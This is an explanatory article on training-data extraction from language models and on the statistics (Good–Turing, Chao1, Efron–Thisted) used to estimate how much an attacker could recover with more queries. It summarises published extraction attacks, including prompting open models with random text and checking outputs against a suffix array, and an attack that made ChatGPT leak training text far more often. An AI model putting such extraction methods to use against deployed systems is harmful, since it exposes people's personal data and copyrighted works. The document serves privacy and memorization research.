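# Estimating how much training data an attacker could extract from a language model as the number of queries grows

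## What is counted, and what a larger query budget buys

Training-data extraction is the recovery of text from a language model's training set by querying the trained model. Developers train these models on vast collections of text, much of it from the web, and the models can repeat some of it word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. Among 1,800 candidate outputs, they confirmed more than 600 verbatim copies, including one that contained a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. More queries would have found more copies, but finding out how many would take billions of queries and cost too much, so researchers estimate the total from a limited sample.

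The total amount of training data that can be extracted bears on how many people a leak could affect, while a single recovered phone number shows that a leak can happen. Carlini and colleagues point out that a leak can do harm even when the information was already public. The details in their example had appeared online as contact information for a software project, but the model could output them in any setting. The amount extracted also matters in copyright, where *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) counts more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI. How much of a work a model holds, and how easily it can be extracted, may decide whether the model itself is legally a copy. A total across all works is less useful for that question, because copyright law generally judges infringement one work at a time. Most measurements report averages,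 a mismatch that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tries to address.

### Why one prompt gives different outputs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A separate procedure then picks a token and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, the token after "Harry" might be "Potter" or "Truman". Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, at least on the same hardware and settings. Deployed systems often pick at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same model can continue "Harry" with "Potter" in one run and "Truman" in another.

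The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if every token in a 50-token passage had a 90% chance, the model would produce the whole passage about 0.5% of the time. Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that. A model that keeps returning the same long passage must therefore be giving unusually high probability to one token after another, and for training text that is nearly always a sign of memorization.

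### Memorization, extraction and what the attacker knows

Memorization is the encoding of specific training text in a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so that the model can reproduce it. Extraction means getting the model to output that text. Text stays memorized whether or not anyone ever sends a prompt that extracts it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, add the word regurgitation for copying that appears in an output, whatever the user intended. Nobody can yet read memorized text directly from the weights, so researchers infer memorization from extraction. A successful extraction shows that the text was in the model, but a failed one doesn't show that it was absent, because the prompt may have been wrong.

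How much a tester finds depends heavily on what the tester already has. Text counts as discoverably memorized if the model produces it when prompted with the words that precede it in the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a training set that contains "My phone number is 555-6789". The tester enters the first four words and checks whether the model continues with the number. In the usual version, the prompt (the prefix) and the continuation the model must produce (the suffix) are each 50 tokens long. This test requires the training text, which an outsider seldom has.

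Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define extractable memorization as training text that an adversary without access to the training set can make the model produce. The attacker must be able to query the model and needs some way to tell which outputs are copies.

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes discoverable memorization as a loose upper bound on what an adversary could recover, and actual attacks as a loose lower bound. The upper bound depends on how long a prefix the tester supplies. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards heavily duplicated text, a six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token prefix. The upper bound is also not strict, since Nasr and colleagues used random prompts to recover some strings that the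 prefix test had missed, probably because that test had followed only the greedy continuation.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Suppose someone sends 2,000 queries to each of two models trained on the same billion passages, and each output is either one memorized passage or fresh text. The first model returns the same software licence 1,000 times, while the second returns 20 different memorized passages once each.

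By share of output, the first model looks fifty times worse, with 50% of its answers memorized against 1% for the second. The unique count, meaning the number of different memorized strings seen so far, reverses the order, with 1 for the first model and 20 for the second. The total that unlimited queries would recover may still be 1 for the first model, if the licence is all it has memorized. For the second it is very probably far above 20, because none of the strings found so far has repeated, so there is no sign that new ones are becoming rarer. Dividing the total by the billion passages gives the recoverable share of the training set, which would be one billionth for the first model if its total is 1.

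Nasr and colleagues raise this difficulty about their own output rates, which lay mostly between 0.1% and 1% of generated tokens. A model that kept repeating one memorized sequence would have a high rate while revealing almost nothing. They found that this was not common in the nine open models they tested, but milder forms of it exist. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, traced the outputs of three models back to their complete training sets. In three of four pairings of model and training set, the models reproduced at least as much text with no prompt as with prefixes from real training documents. Most of the text reproduced without a prompt was duplicated licences, code and templates. With everyday sentences as prompts, at most 0.03% of outputs were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, against 0.14% to 0.52% with training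 prefixes. The rate of memorized output therefore depends on both the model and how it is prompted.

Shares of the training set need even more care, because they depend on the unit in the denominator and on the test. For the same 600 or so passages from GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues give a share of at least 0.00000015% of the training data, while Nasr and colleagues give roughly 0.00001%, more than sixty times as much. In the 2022 prefix test, the share for the six-billion-parameter model was 1% or more of its training set. That figure is much higher both because the model was different and because the tester had the training data and could prompt with it.

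### How the unique count grows with the number of queries

Take one memorized string, call it string i, and let p_i be the chance that a single query returns it. The chance that a query misses it is 1 − p_i, and the chance that n independent queries all miss it is (1 − p_i)^n. So the string turns up at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n. A string with probability 0.5 should appear within about 2 samples, and one with probability 0.002 within about 500, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, illustrate. Adding up over all memorized strings gives the expected number of different strings after n queries:

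E[U(n)] = Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Ecologists use the same expression for the number of species they expect to see after n samples; *Diversity, stability, and reproducibility in stochastically assembled microbial ecosystems* (2017) derives it the same way. The formula assumes that the queries are independent and that the prompting method stays fixed, but the strings need not be independent of one another. Two strings from the same web page may tend to appear together, which makes the count vary more but does not change its average.

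After n queries, the next one adds Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)^n new strings on average. Every term in that sum shrinks as n grows, so the curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. Common strings appear early and then repeat, while rare ones appear gradually. On average, one output contains Σ_i p_i memorized strings, so that is the expected gain from the first query. The curve's final height is the number of strings whose p_i is above zero. A few common strings can therefore produce a steep start and a low final height.

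Two hypothetical models show how much these can differ. Model A has memorized 1,000 strings, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being extracted per query. Model B has memorized a million strings, each with a 1 in 100 million chance per query.

| Queries | Different strings from A | Different strings from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 1,000 | about 95,000 |
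| Unlimited | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Anyone who stopped at 1,000 queries would rank the models in the wrong order. A slowdown in new strings can also be misleading. A single model that had memorized both sets of strings would yield 0.11 new strings per query at first and 0.01 after 100,000 queries, even though 99.8% of its memorized strings would still be unseen.

Real models behave like this. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of two openly released research models, and had 811,384 different 50-token strings from Pythia 1.4B and 591,475 from the larger GPT-Neo 6B. With many more queries the order reversed. The smaller model's supply of new strings decayed faster, which they date to about 60 billion queries, and the larger model had the higher total. Fitting a smooth curve to the early points does not reliably predict the total, because formulas that match the observed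 part equally well can diverge widely beyond it. *Estimating the number of species to attain sufficient representation* (2016) notes this problem for animal surveys. Statisticians have better tools, which use the number of kinds that appear exactly once or twice in a sample.

Even an "unlimited" number of queries needs a limit in practice, because a system that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every possible string some chance above zero. An infinite number of queries would in principle return the entire training set along with everything else. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give the example of a string with probability 10^−21. A 95% chance of seeing it once requires about 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. They propose including a query budget in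 the definition of extractable memorization. A string would qualify only if it is more probable than comparable text from outside the training set and a fixed procedure almost certainly produces it within the budget. This seems right for anyone assessing an attack, though it means that a total without a stated budget is incomplete.

### Why the usual unit is an exact match of 50 tokens

Short matches can happen by accident. To see how long accidental matches get, Nasr and colleagues compared their reference text with news articles written after its collection, which could not have been in it. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to set a safe minimum of 50 tokens. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) equates 50 tokens with roughly 37 words, calls it the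 field's standard minimum, and rejects a recent measurement of book memorization that counted runs of five words. The conversion varies with the material. In the training set that Carlini and colleagues used, which included computer code, 50 tokens averaged only 25 words.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), Cooper and colleagues tested the threshold directly. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 newer Wikipedia passages. With 10-token suffixes, the test counted 7.54% of the training passages as extracted, but also 1.84% of the newer ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction came from predictable text. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one newer passage behind the second figure turned out to have been in the training data.

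Even a long match does not always show that a model memorized the text. GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data, still completed about 6% of the 50-token suffixes in the duplicate-heavy sample of Carlini and colleagues, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The GPT-Neo model of similar size, trained on the data from which the sample was drawn, completed 40%. For this reason Nasr and colleagues also discard repetitive output such as blank space and lists of numbers. A match is also not evidence of memorization if the prompt already contains the passage, since a capable model can copy it from there.

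Requiring exact matches is practical because a computer can quickly look up exact strings in terabytes of text. However, a copy with a changed comma every few words is not counted. A copied run of 60 tokens contains eleven different 50-token strings, each starting one token later than the last, so counts of unique 50-token strings, which researchers call 50-grams, run well above counts of separate passages.

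### Why one attack gives a lower bound

Each p_i in the formula is specific to one attack, meaning one model, one way of choosing prompts and one decoding rule. A model might almost never produce a string when prompted with random web snippets, but produce it half the time when given the right opening sentence. A single attack therefore gives only a lower bound on what all possible attacks could recover, and that bound may be far below the true amount. OpenAI's ChatGPT seemed to leak almost nothing under the standard attack, until Nasr and colleagues found another that extracted training text 150 times as often.

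Checking lowers the count further when a developer keeps the training set secret, because researchers can confirm only the copies that also appear in the public text they have collected. The rest are treated as original writing. Both effects lower the count, but false matches raise it, and with enough of them the count is no longer a lower bound.

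## Estimating how many kinds remain unseen: the statistics from 1943 on

Mark and recapture is a simple way to estimate a total from samples. Biologists using it to count animals catch and mark N of them, release them, and later catch K animals, of which L are marked. The marked share of the second catch, L/K, should be close to the marked share of the whole population, so the total is about NK/L. If they mark 200 fish and later catch 150, of which 10 are marked, the estimate is 200 × 150 / 10 = 3,000. For a language model, the two catches would be two batches of queries, and the marked animals would be the memorized strings that the first batch returned.

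This works only if every animal is equally easy to catch. Suppose a lake holds 1,000 bold fish, each with a 50% chance of being caught on a given day, and 9,000 shy fish, each with a 1% chance. Each day's catch averages 590 fish, and about 251 fish are caught on both days, nearly all of them bold. The formula gives about 1,390 fish instead of 10,000. Memorized strings can differ far more than these fish in how likely they are to appear in a query's output, so mark and recapture would badly undercount them.

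Other fields have the same problem. Bunge and Fitzpatrick, in *Estimating the Number of Species*, cite linguists estimating the size of an author's vocabulary and numismatists estimating how many dies were used to strike an ancient coin issue. The methods below all allow some kinds to be more common than others.

### The chance that the next observation is new

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method he had worked out with Alan Turing for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces the method to their codebreaking in the Second World War.

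If an attacker makes n + 1 independent queries, each returning at most one memorized string, the last query finds a new string when it returns one that is absent from the first n. That string then appears exactly once in all n + 1 queries. Its single appearance is equally likely to fall at any of the n + 1 positions, so the chance that the last query finds a new string is the expected number of strings that appear exactly once, divided by n + 1. Lee and Böhme (2024) state this as an exact identity in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*. Both sides equal Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)^n, the expected gain from one more query.

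Only n queries are in hand, so Good and Turing used those. If f1 is the number of strings that have appeared exactly once so far, then

chance that the next query returns a new string ≈ f1 / n

Strings that have appeared only once are informative about those still unseen, because each probably has many equally rare companions that have not appeared. Strings as common as one that has appeared fifty times have almost certainly been seen already. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni, in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator*, describe the extreme case of n observations that are all different. Simple frequencies would give each of them a probability of 1/n and leave no probability for anything unseen, although the next observation is very likely to be new. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation is new is n/n, or 100%.

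The estimate is reliable without any assumption about how common the different strings are. Lee and Böhme cite a bound of 2/(n + 1) on its average error. Skorski derives a worst case for the typical error of a single estimate, which is about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 observations. However, this accuracy applies to the probability of seeing something new, not to the number of unseen strings. A 1% chance of something new could come from 100 unseen strings or from a million much rarer ones.

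### A lower bound on the total

To get from a probability to a count, the statistician Anne Chao also used f2, the number of kinds that have appeared exactly twice. Her 1984 paper dealt with the number of classes in a population, and *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality* (2017) describes how she extended the idea in 1987 to animals that biologists catch repeatedly. The resulting estimate, now known as Chao1, is

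total ≥ number observed + f1² / (2·f2)

Let λ_i = n·p_i be the expected number of times string i appears in n queries. For a rare string, the probabilities of zero, one and two appearances are close to e^(−λ_i), λ_i·e^(−λ_i) and λ_i²·e^(−λ_i)/2. If N strings all have the same λ, then f1 is about Nλe^(−λ) and f2 is about Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Substituting these into the formula gives Ne^(−λ), the expected number of unseen strings.

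When the strings differ, the formula gives too little. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products, implies that

(Σ λ_i·e^(−λ_i))² ≤ (Σ e^(−λ_i)) × (Σ λ_i²·e^(−λ_i))

The left side is the square of the expected f1. On the right, the first factor is the expected number of unseen strings and the second is twice the expected f2. So the number of unseen strings is at least f1²/(2·f2), with equality only if all the strings are equally common. In effect, Chao1 treats the unseen strings as if they were about as common as those that have appeared once or twice, but they are usually rarer.

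The inequality holds for expected counts, so an unlucky sample can still push the estimate above the true number, especially when f2 is small. If f2 is zero, the formula fails. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many useful prompt fragments a search has missed, and avoids the zero case by replacing the added term with f1(f1 − 1)/(2(f2 + 1)). The paper also warns that Chao1 tends to underestimate.

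### How far below the truth the estimate can fall

Suppose a model holds 1,001,000 strings, of which 1,000 are common, each with a probability of 0.0005 per query, and a million are rare, each with a probability of 0.00000001. The table gives the average results for samples of three sizes.

| Queries | Different strings | f1 | f2 | Good–Turing chance of a new string | Chao1 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
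| 10,000 | 1,093 | 134 | 84 | 1.3% | about 1,200 |
| 1 million | 10,950 | 9,900 | 50 | 1.0% | about 1,001,000 |
| 10 million | 96,163 | 90,484 | 4,524 | 0.9% | about 1,001,000 |

After 10,000 queries, the Good–Turing estimate is accurate. The true chance that the next query produces a new string is 1.3%, and by Skorski's formula the estimate's typical error is only 0.17 percentage points. But Chao1 gives a total of about 1,200 strings, less than 1/800 of the true number. Mark and recapture does no better, since two batches of 10,000 queries would give about 1,210. Another 10,000 queries would bring the number of different strings found to 1,200, Chao1's estimate of the total, and about 1 in 100 queries would still produce a new one.

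The error comes from f2. About 100 of the 134 strings that have appeared once are rare, but nearly all of the 84 that have appeared twice are common. Chao1 combines the two numbers as if they described the same group. After a million queries, every common string has appeared hundreds of times and no longer counts toward f1 or f2. The remaining strings are all equally rare, the one case where Chao1 is exact, so the estimate jumps to the right answer. Real models are unlikely to have just two groups, so there would usually be even rarer strings that the estimate misses.

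### Why no method can give an upper bound

Someone with only the first 10,000 queries could not have detected the mistake. If the million rare strings were replaced with 10,000 strings that have a probability of one in a million each, the total would be 11,000, but 10,000 queries would still return 1,093 different strings on average, with f1 at 133 and f2 at 85. If they were replaced with a billion strings at one in 100 billion each, the averages would be 1,093, 134 and 84. The totals in the three models differ by a factor of up to 90,000, but 10,000 queries give almost the same average counts in each.

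Any number of strings could be added to a model's possible outputs with a combined probability of only one in a million per query. In 10,000 queries, the chance that any of them appears is at most 1%. An upper limit that was reliable for every possible model would have to allow for these strings, however many there were, so it would have to be infinite. *Estimating the number of classes* (Mao and Lindsay, 2007) gives the corresponding formal result that confidence intervals for the number of classes must be one-sided, with a lower limit but no upper one.

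An upper bound therefore needs an assumption about how rare a kind can be. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain that statisticians commonly assume that every kind has a probability of at least 1/k, where k is known. Estimating the total number of kinds to within a fixed fraction of k then takes on the order of k/log k observations. Nobody knows such a minimum probability for the strings in a language model, but a query budget can partly replace it, because strings too rare to appear within the budget don't matter.

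### Predicting what a larger sample would contain

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes how much one could ever discover from how much one will discover with a given amount of further effort. The second is easier to estimate and more relevant to an attacker with a limited budget.

Work on it began with butterflies. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping in Malaya with a table of his catches. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring, and the two of them published on the problem with C. B. Williams in 1943. Good and G. H. Toulmin improved on Fisher's answer in 1956. Their estimate alternately adds and subtracts the entries in Corbet's table, up to the species he had caught 15 times:

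118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

Let t be the extrapolation factor, the size of the extra sample divided by the size of the one in hand. A string with expected count λ_i is missing from the first sample with probability e^(−λ_i), and it appears in the extra sample with probability 1 − e^(−tλ_i). Writing the second expression as a power series gives tλ_i − (tλ_i)²/2 + (tλ_i)³/6 − … . When each term is multiplied by e^(−λ_i) and summed over all strings, the results are the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, times powers of t:

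expected number of new strings = t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − …

For a very small extra sample, only the first term matters. It equals the Good–Turing chance multiplied by the number of extra queries. The later terms correct for new strings that would turn up more than once.

For t up to 1, the method works whatever the probabilities are. Eriksson solves an open problem by supplying margins of error for this range. At t = 1, the standard error is the square root of the number of kinds seen plus the number predicted. Corbet's table lists 435 species caught 15 times or fewer, so the standard error on his 75 new species is at least 23, and a 95% interval runs from about 31 to 119 or wider. This calculation assumes that he caught each butterfly independently. Eriksson doubts this, since butterflies of the same species tend to gather in the same places.

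The formula breaks down when t is greater than 1, because the powers of t grow faster than the counts shrink. For four more years in Malaya, t is 2, and the 6 species in the last column of the table, which were caught 15 times, each get a weight of 2^15 = 32,768. The formula then predicts 8,388 new species, more than a hundred times its prediction for two years. If Corbet had caught just one of those 6 species 14 times instead of 15, the prediction would be minus 40,764.

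Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted published a remedy in 1976, in a paper on how many words Shakespeare knew. Words in his works took the place of butterflies, and those used only once or twice gave evidence of others he knew but never wrote down. They kept the same series but shrank its later terms. They multiplied the i-th term by the probability of getting at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t), so terms after the k-th disappear. For Corbet's table at t = 2, k = 8 gives a believable 136 new species. But the answer now depends on k, and is 122 with k = 7 and 153 with k = 9.

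### The limit at log n

For forty years nobody could prove how well the Efron–Thisted weights worked. Orlitsky and colleagues showed that using them amounts to stopping the series at a random point and averaging over the possible stopping points. Stopping early makes the estimate too high or too low depending on where the series stops, and averaging cancels much of that error. They used this to prove the first guarantees for t above 1 and to find slightly better weights.

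The error measure is the squared error under the least favourable set of probabilities, divided by (nt)², the square of the largest number of new kinds that the extra sample could contain. Apart from constant factors, it falls as n^(−1/t). For a fixed t, it approaches zero as n grows, but if t grows in proportion to log n, it stops shrinking. No other method can predict much further ahead, because such a method could also be used to estimate the total number of kinds more accurately than is mathematically possible.

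In the worst case, therefore, prediction is reliable only up to a t of the order of log n, which grows very slowly. The natural logarithm of n is 9.2 for 10,000 queries and 20.7 for a billion, so making a hundred thousand times as many queries only roughly doubles the factor by which one can extrapolate. In the example with common and rare strings, going from 10,000 queries to 10 million means t = 999, about a hundred times log n.

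The limit is not a sharp cut-off, and most real data are easier to extrapolate from than the worst case. Orlitsky and colleagues predicted the number of different words in *Hamlet*, which has 4,804 among its 31,999 words, and found that a fifth of the text (t = 4) was enough for an accurate estimate. Eriksson found less encouraging results with smaller samples. With about 1,000 words drawn at random from *Hamlet*, intervals that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so in 86% of trials at t = 2 and only 15% at t = 5. For American surnames, coverage was 48% at t = 2 and zero at t = 5. Eriksson's own estimator, which chooses the weights by minimizing the worst-case error, kept its coverage near 95% in all four tests, so the older weights, and not the distance alone, caused the failures at t = 5.

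Predicting much further ahead requires an assumption about the rare kinds, commonly a power law, under which the number of kinds increases steadily as their probability falls. For this case, Eriksson recommends estimating the number of new kinds as S·((1 + t)^α − 1), where S is the number seen so far and α is f1/S. Corbet had already noticed that f1/S seemed to stay constant as a collection grew. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the assumption. Applied to the first 10,000 queries in the example, the formula predicts about 2,500 different strings after 10 million queries, but the true number is 96,000.

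### KnowSum: estimating how many theorems a model knows

Researchers have since applied these estimators to memorized text and to knowledge more broadly. In *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) introduced KnowSum, a procedure for estimating how many facts of a given type a language model could produce, including those it has not yet produced. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times for a list of 20 mathematical theorems, and 3,000 times for a list of 50 human diseases. They checked the answers against Wikipedia, two mathematical databases and a medical catalogue, discarded invalid ones and merged different names for the same item. They then applied the Efron–Thisted weights to the number of items that appeared once, twice and so on, to predict how many new items would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

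The predictions changed some rankings. ChatGPT-3.5 named more different theorems than ChatGPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). Across the theorem and disease tests, the share of their estimated knowledge that models expressed ranged from 19% to 100%. Only 14 of the 36 figures lie between 20 and 50%, the range Li and colleagues conclude is typical.

The choice of t = 100 is hard to defend. Li and colleagues count every list entry as an observation, so n is 600,000 for theorems and 150,000 for diseases. Their t is about eight times the logarithms of these numbers, which are 13.3 and 11.9. For a t that large, the guarantee from Orlitsky and colleagues has no practical value. Leaving out constants, the worst-case error it allows is about 0.83, while always guessing half the maximum gives an error of no more than 0.25. The error on real data could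 still be smaller. When Li and colleagues hid part of their data and predicted it from the rest, the predictions matched well, but the largest t they could test this way was 3.

They chose 100 because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. This would happen with any data because they set k to 6, 8 or 10, and for a fixed k the Efron–Thisted weights approach fixed values as t grows. With k = 8, the weights on the numbers of items seen once, twice, three times and four times approach 8, −28, 56 and −70. By t = 100 they have reached 7.7, −26.4, 52.4 and −65.2. The levelling off is therefore not a sign that the model has run out of theorems.

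Weights this large also make the estimated totals sensitive to small changes in the counts. Gemini 1.5 Flash named 100 theorems, and its estimated total was 515. If one theorem had come up four times instead of three, the estimate would have dropped by about 118.

In another test, Li and colleagues had the models answer 340 biomedical questions and counted the subject keywords attached to the correct answers. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would give a seen share of 14.7% with k = 6, 11.6% with k = 8 and 9.6% with k = 10, whatever the model. The reported shares were 15% for the two models with k = 6, 12 to 14% for the six with k = 8 and 10% for the one with k = 10, so the result depended almost entirely on k. Estimates at t = 3, which the hidden-data test supports, would have been a better basis for comparing the models.

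Asking for lists causes another problem because the entries in a list are not independent. A list that already includes the Pythagorean theorem is unlikely to include it again, and the theorem appeared about once in each of Gemini's 30,000 lists. Eriksson argues that each group of linked items, such as a list, a day's catch of butterflies or a pack of trading cards, should count as one independent observation. The Good–Toulmin estimate still works for t up to 1, but its worst-case error can grow in proportion to the size of the groups, and no satisfactory method yet exists for calculating margins of error when the items in a group are strongly linked. Memorized text also comes in groups, because the overlapping 50-grams of a copied passage appear together.

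## From 600 strings to millions: open models, 2019 to 2023

The first extraction experiments had nothing unseen to estimate, because the researchers had planted the secrets themselves. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to a small model's training text. They then ranked all one billion possible nine-digit endings by the probability that the trained model gave them. Their measure, exposure, compares the planted secret's rank with the number of possibilities:

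exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

A secret that ranks first among a billion possibilities has an exposure of about 30, and one in the middle of the ranking has an exposure of 1. Ranking every possibility is slow, so they usually ranked a sample and fitted a curve to estimate the exposure. These estimates can exceed 30. In their tests, a search for the most probable ending always recovered the planted number when the estimated exposure was above 33, and never when it was below 31.

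They also looked for real secrets by training separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, who had sent credit card or social security numbers. They recovered three of the ten such numbers they list. But an exposure test requires the tester to know or have planted the secret, so it doesn't show how many other strings a model has memorized.

### GPT-2 and the limits of checking by hand

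In their 2020 study of GPT-2, Carlini and colleagues searched for memorized text without knowing in advance what it would be. They generated 600,000 outputs of 256 tokens each. A third had no prompt, a third had no prompt but extra randomness in the first 20 tokens, and a third were prompted with 5 to 10 tokens of web text. They ranked each third in six ways by signs of memorization. One ranking favoured text that GPT-2 predicted easily but an ordinary compression program could not shrink much.

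The researchers picked 100 of the top 1,000 outputs in each of the 18 rankings, which gave 1,800 candidates. One of four authors searched the web for each candidate, and the developers of GPT-2 then compared the candidates with the original training data. These checks found 604 different memorized examples. In the best ranking, 67 of the 100 candidates were memorized.

The three ways of generating text contributed 191, 140 and 273 examples, which add up to exactly 604, so either no two methods produced the same example or the count did not account for overlap. If there was no overlap, a mark-and-recapture estimate of the total would be infinite. At the very least, there was no sign that the methods were close to finding every extractable example.

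Nasr and colleagues estimate that these examples make up 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, which seems too low. That share of 40 gigabytes is only 4,000 characters, or fewer than seven per example. At 200 characters each, the 604 examples would make up about 0.0003%. Both figures are far below the roughly 1% that prefix tests later found for other models.

This gap may have existed because short prompts from someone without the training data extract very little, or because they extract a great deal that nobody had time to verify. Carlini and colleagues had checked only 0.3% of their outputs and called their result an extremely loose lower bound. Generating more text would not have helped them much, because someone would have had to search the web for each new candidate.

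When Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-2 again with similarly short prompts and automatic checking, they found 165,628 different memorized 50-grams in a billion tokens of output. This is 274 times the earlier count, partly because they generated 6.5 times as much text and counted overlapping 50-grams instead of separate examples. About 0.135% of their output was memorized. At that rate, the 154 million tokens from the 2020 study would have contained about 207,000 memorized tokens, enough for at most 4,100 separate copies of 50 tokens or more. Checking all of the old output might therefore have multiplied the count by up to about seven. The larger benefit of automatic checking was that it made generating billions of tokens worthwhile.

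### An index of the whole training set

Nasr and colleagues ran their main experiment on nine models from the GPT-Neo, Pythia and RedPajama families, whose developers had published both the weights and the training data. They prompted each model with blocks of five consecutive tokens, picked at random from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia. They generated a separate output for each prompt until they had a billion tokens from each model. They used the training data only to check the results.

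They did the checking with a suffix array, an index that makes it possible to find any string in a very large text. A suffix here means everything from a given position to the end of the text, not the 50-token continuation of a prefix test. The word "banana" has six suffixes, which in alphabetical order are:

a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana

A search for "nan" in "banana" can start by comparing it with a suffix near the middle of the sorted list, such as "anana". "Nan" comes later in the alphabet, so only the last three suffixes remain. It also comes after "na", which leaves "nana". This begins with "nan", so "banana" contains the string. The index needs to store only the starting positions of the sorted suffixes, which are 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, counting from zero.

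Each comparison halves the number of remaining entries, so doubling the length of the text adds only one comparison. Searching all of the Pile, the training set of about 825 gigabytes of text for the GPT-Neo and Pythia models, takes about 40 comparisons. Joining the documents into one long string lets one index cover them all. The search finds a copy anywhere in the training set, even if the copy is unrelated to the prompt.

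The totals depend on the usual threshold of 50 consecutive tokens, but Nasr and colleagues report the same overall trends with thresholds of 40 or 100. Across the nine models, the number of different memorized 50-grams in a billion tokens ranged from 365,479 to 2,899,995.

### Four estimates from the same billion tokens

Nasr and colleagues then asked how much an attacker could extract with unlimited queries. They ruled out mark-and-recapture and applied four other methods to the same output. The table gives their results for four of the models.

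| Model | Different 50-grams found | Chao1 | Chiu | Zelterman | Sequential Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 6B | 591,475 | 2,290,163 | 2,494,263 | 2,472,116 | 3,564,957 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 2,410,939 | 2,634,185 | 2,666,165 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 4,233,785 | 4,614,971 | 4,643,756 | 6,762,021 |
| RedPajama 7B | 2,899,995 | 5,867,859 | 6,468,459 | 6,367,771 | 11,329,930 |

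Three of the methods are formulas. Chao1 uses f1 and f2, the numbers of strings that have appeared once and twice. The estimator of Chiu and colleagues adds a correction based on the numbers that have appeared three and four times. Daniel Zelterman's estimator uses f1 and f2 to work out how often a typical rare string should have appeared:

λ = 2·f2 / f1

total ≈ number observed / (1 − e^(−λ))

If every string has an expected count of λ, a fraction 1 − e^(−λ) of the strings should have appeared at least once. Dividing the number of distinct strings observed by that fraction gives the total.

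The Chao1 and Zelterman estimates both depend on the number of strings seen exactly once (f1) and exactly twice (f2), so these counts can be calculated from the estimates. For GPT-Neo 6B, f1 is about 465,000 and f2 is about 64,000. About 79% of the different strings had therefore appeared only once in a billion tokens, which suggests that many more were still unseen.

The fourth method, sequential Good–Turing, is a simulation. Nasr and colleagues first separate how often the model outputs anything memorized from how often a memorized string is new. The first is a fixed probability that is easy to measure from a sample. The second changes as strings accumulate, and the simulation predicts it as follows.

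1. Let n be the number of memorized 50-grams in the output so far, including repeats. The chance that the next one is new is f1/n. About 0.22% of GPT-Neo 6B's output was memorized, so a billion tokens contained at most 2.2 million memorized 50-grams, and the chance was at least 21%.
2. Divide the remaining probability among the strings already found. To do this, replace the count r of each string with the adjusted count (r + 1)·f_(r+1) / f_r. For a string that GPT-Neo 6B had produced once, this is 2 × 64,000 / 465,000, or about 0.27.
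3. Pick an outcome at random using these probabilities. If it is a new string, add it to the record with a count of one. If it is an old string, increase its count by one.
4. Recalculate the probabilities from the updated record and repeat.

The adjustment in the second step is needed because a kind's share of a sample tends to be higher than its true probability if the kind appeared, and lower if it did not. In Sampson's example, a survey of 1,000 birds includes 58 blackbirds and no nightingales. The estimate of 58/1,000 is too high for blackbirds, and the estimate of zero is too low for nightingales.

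The adjusted counts are unreliable for common strings. If one string has appeared 40 times and none has appeared 41 times, the formula gives that string an adjusted count of zero. *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* (Gale and Sampson, 1995) solves this by fitting a straight line to the counts on logarithmic scales, and Nasr and colleagues use this method.

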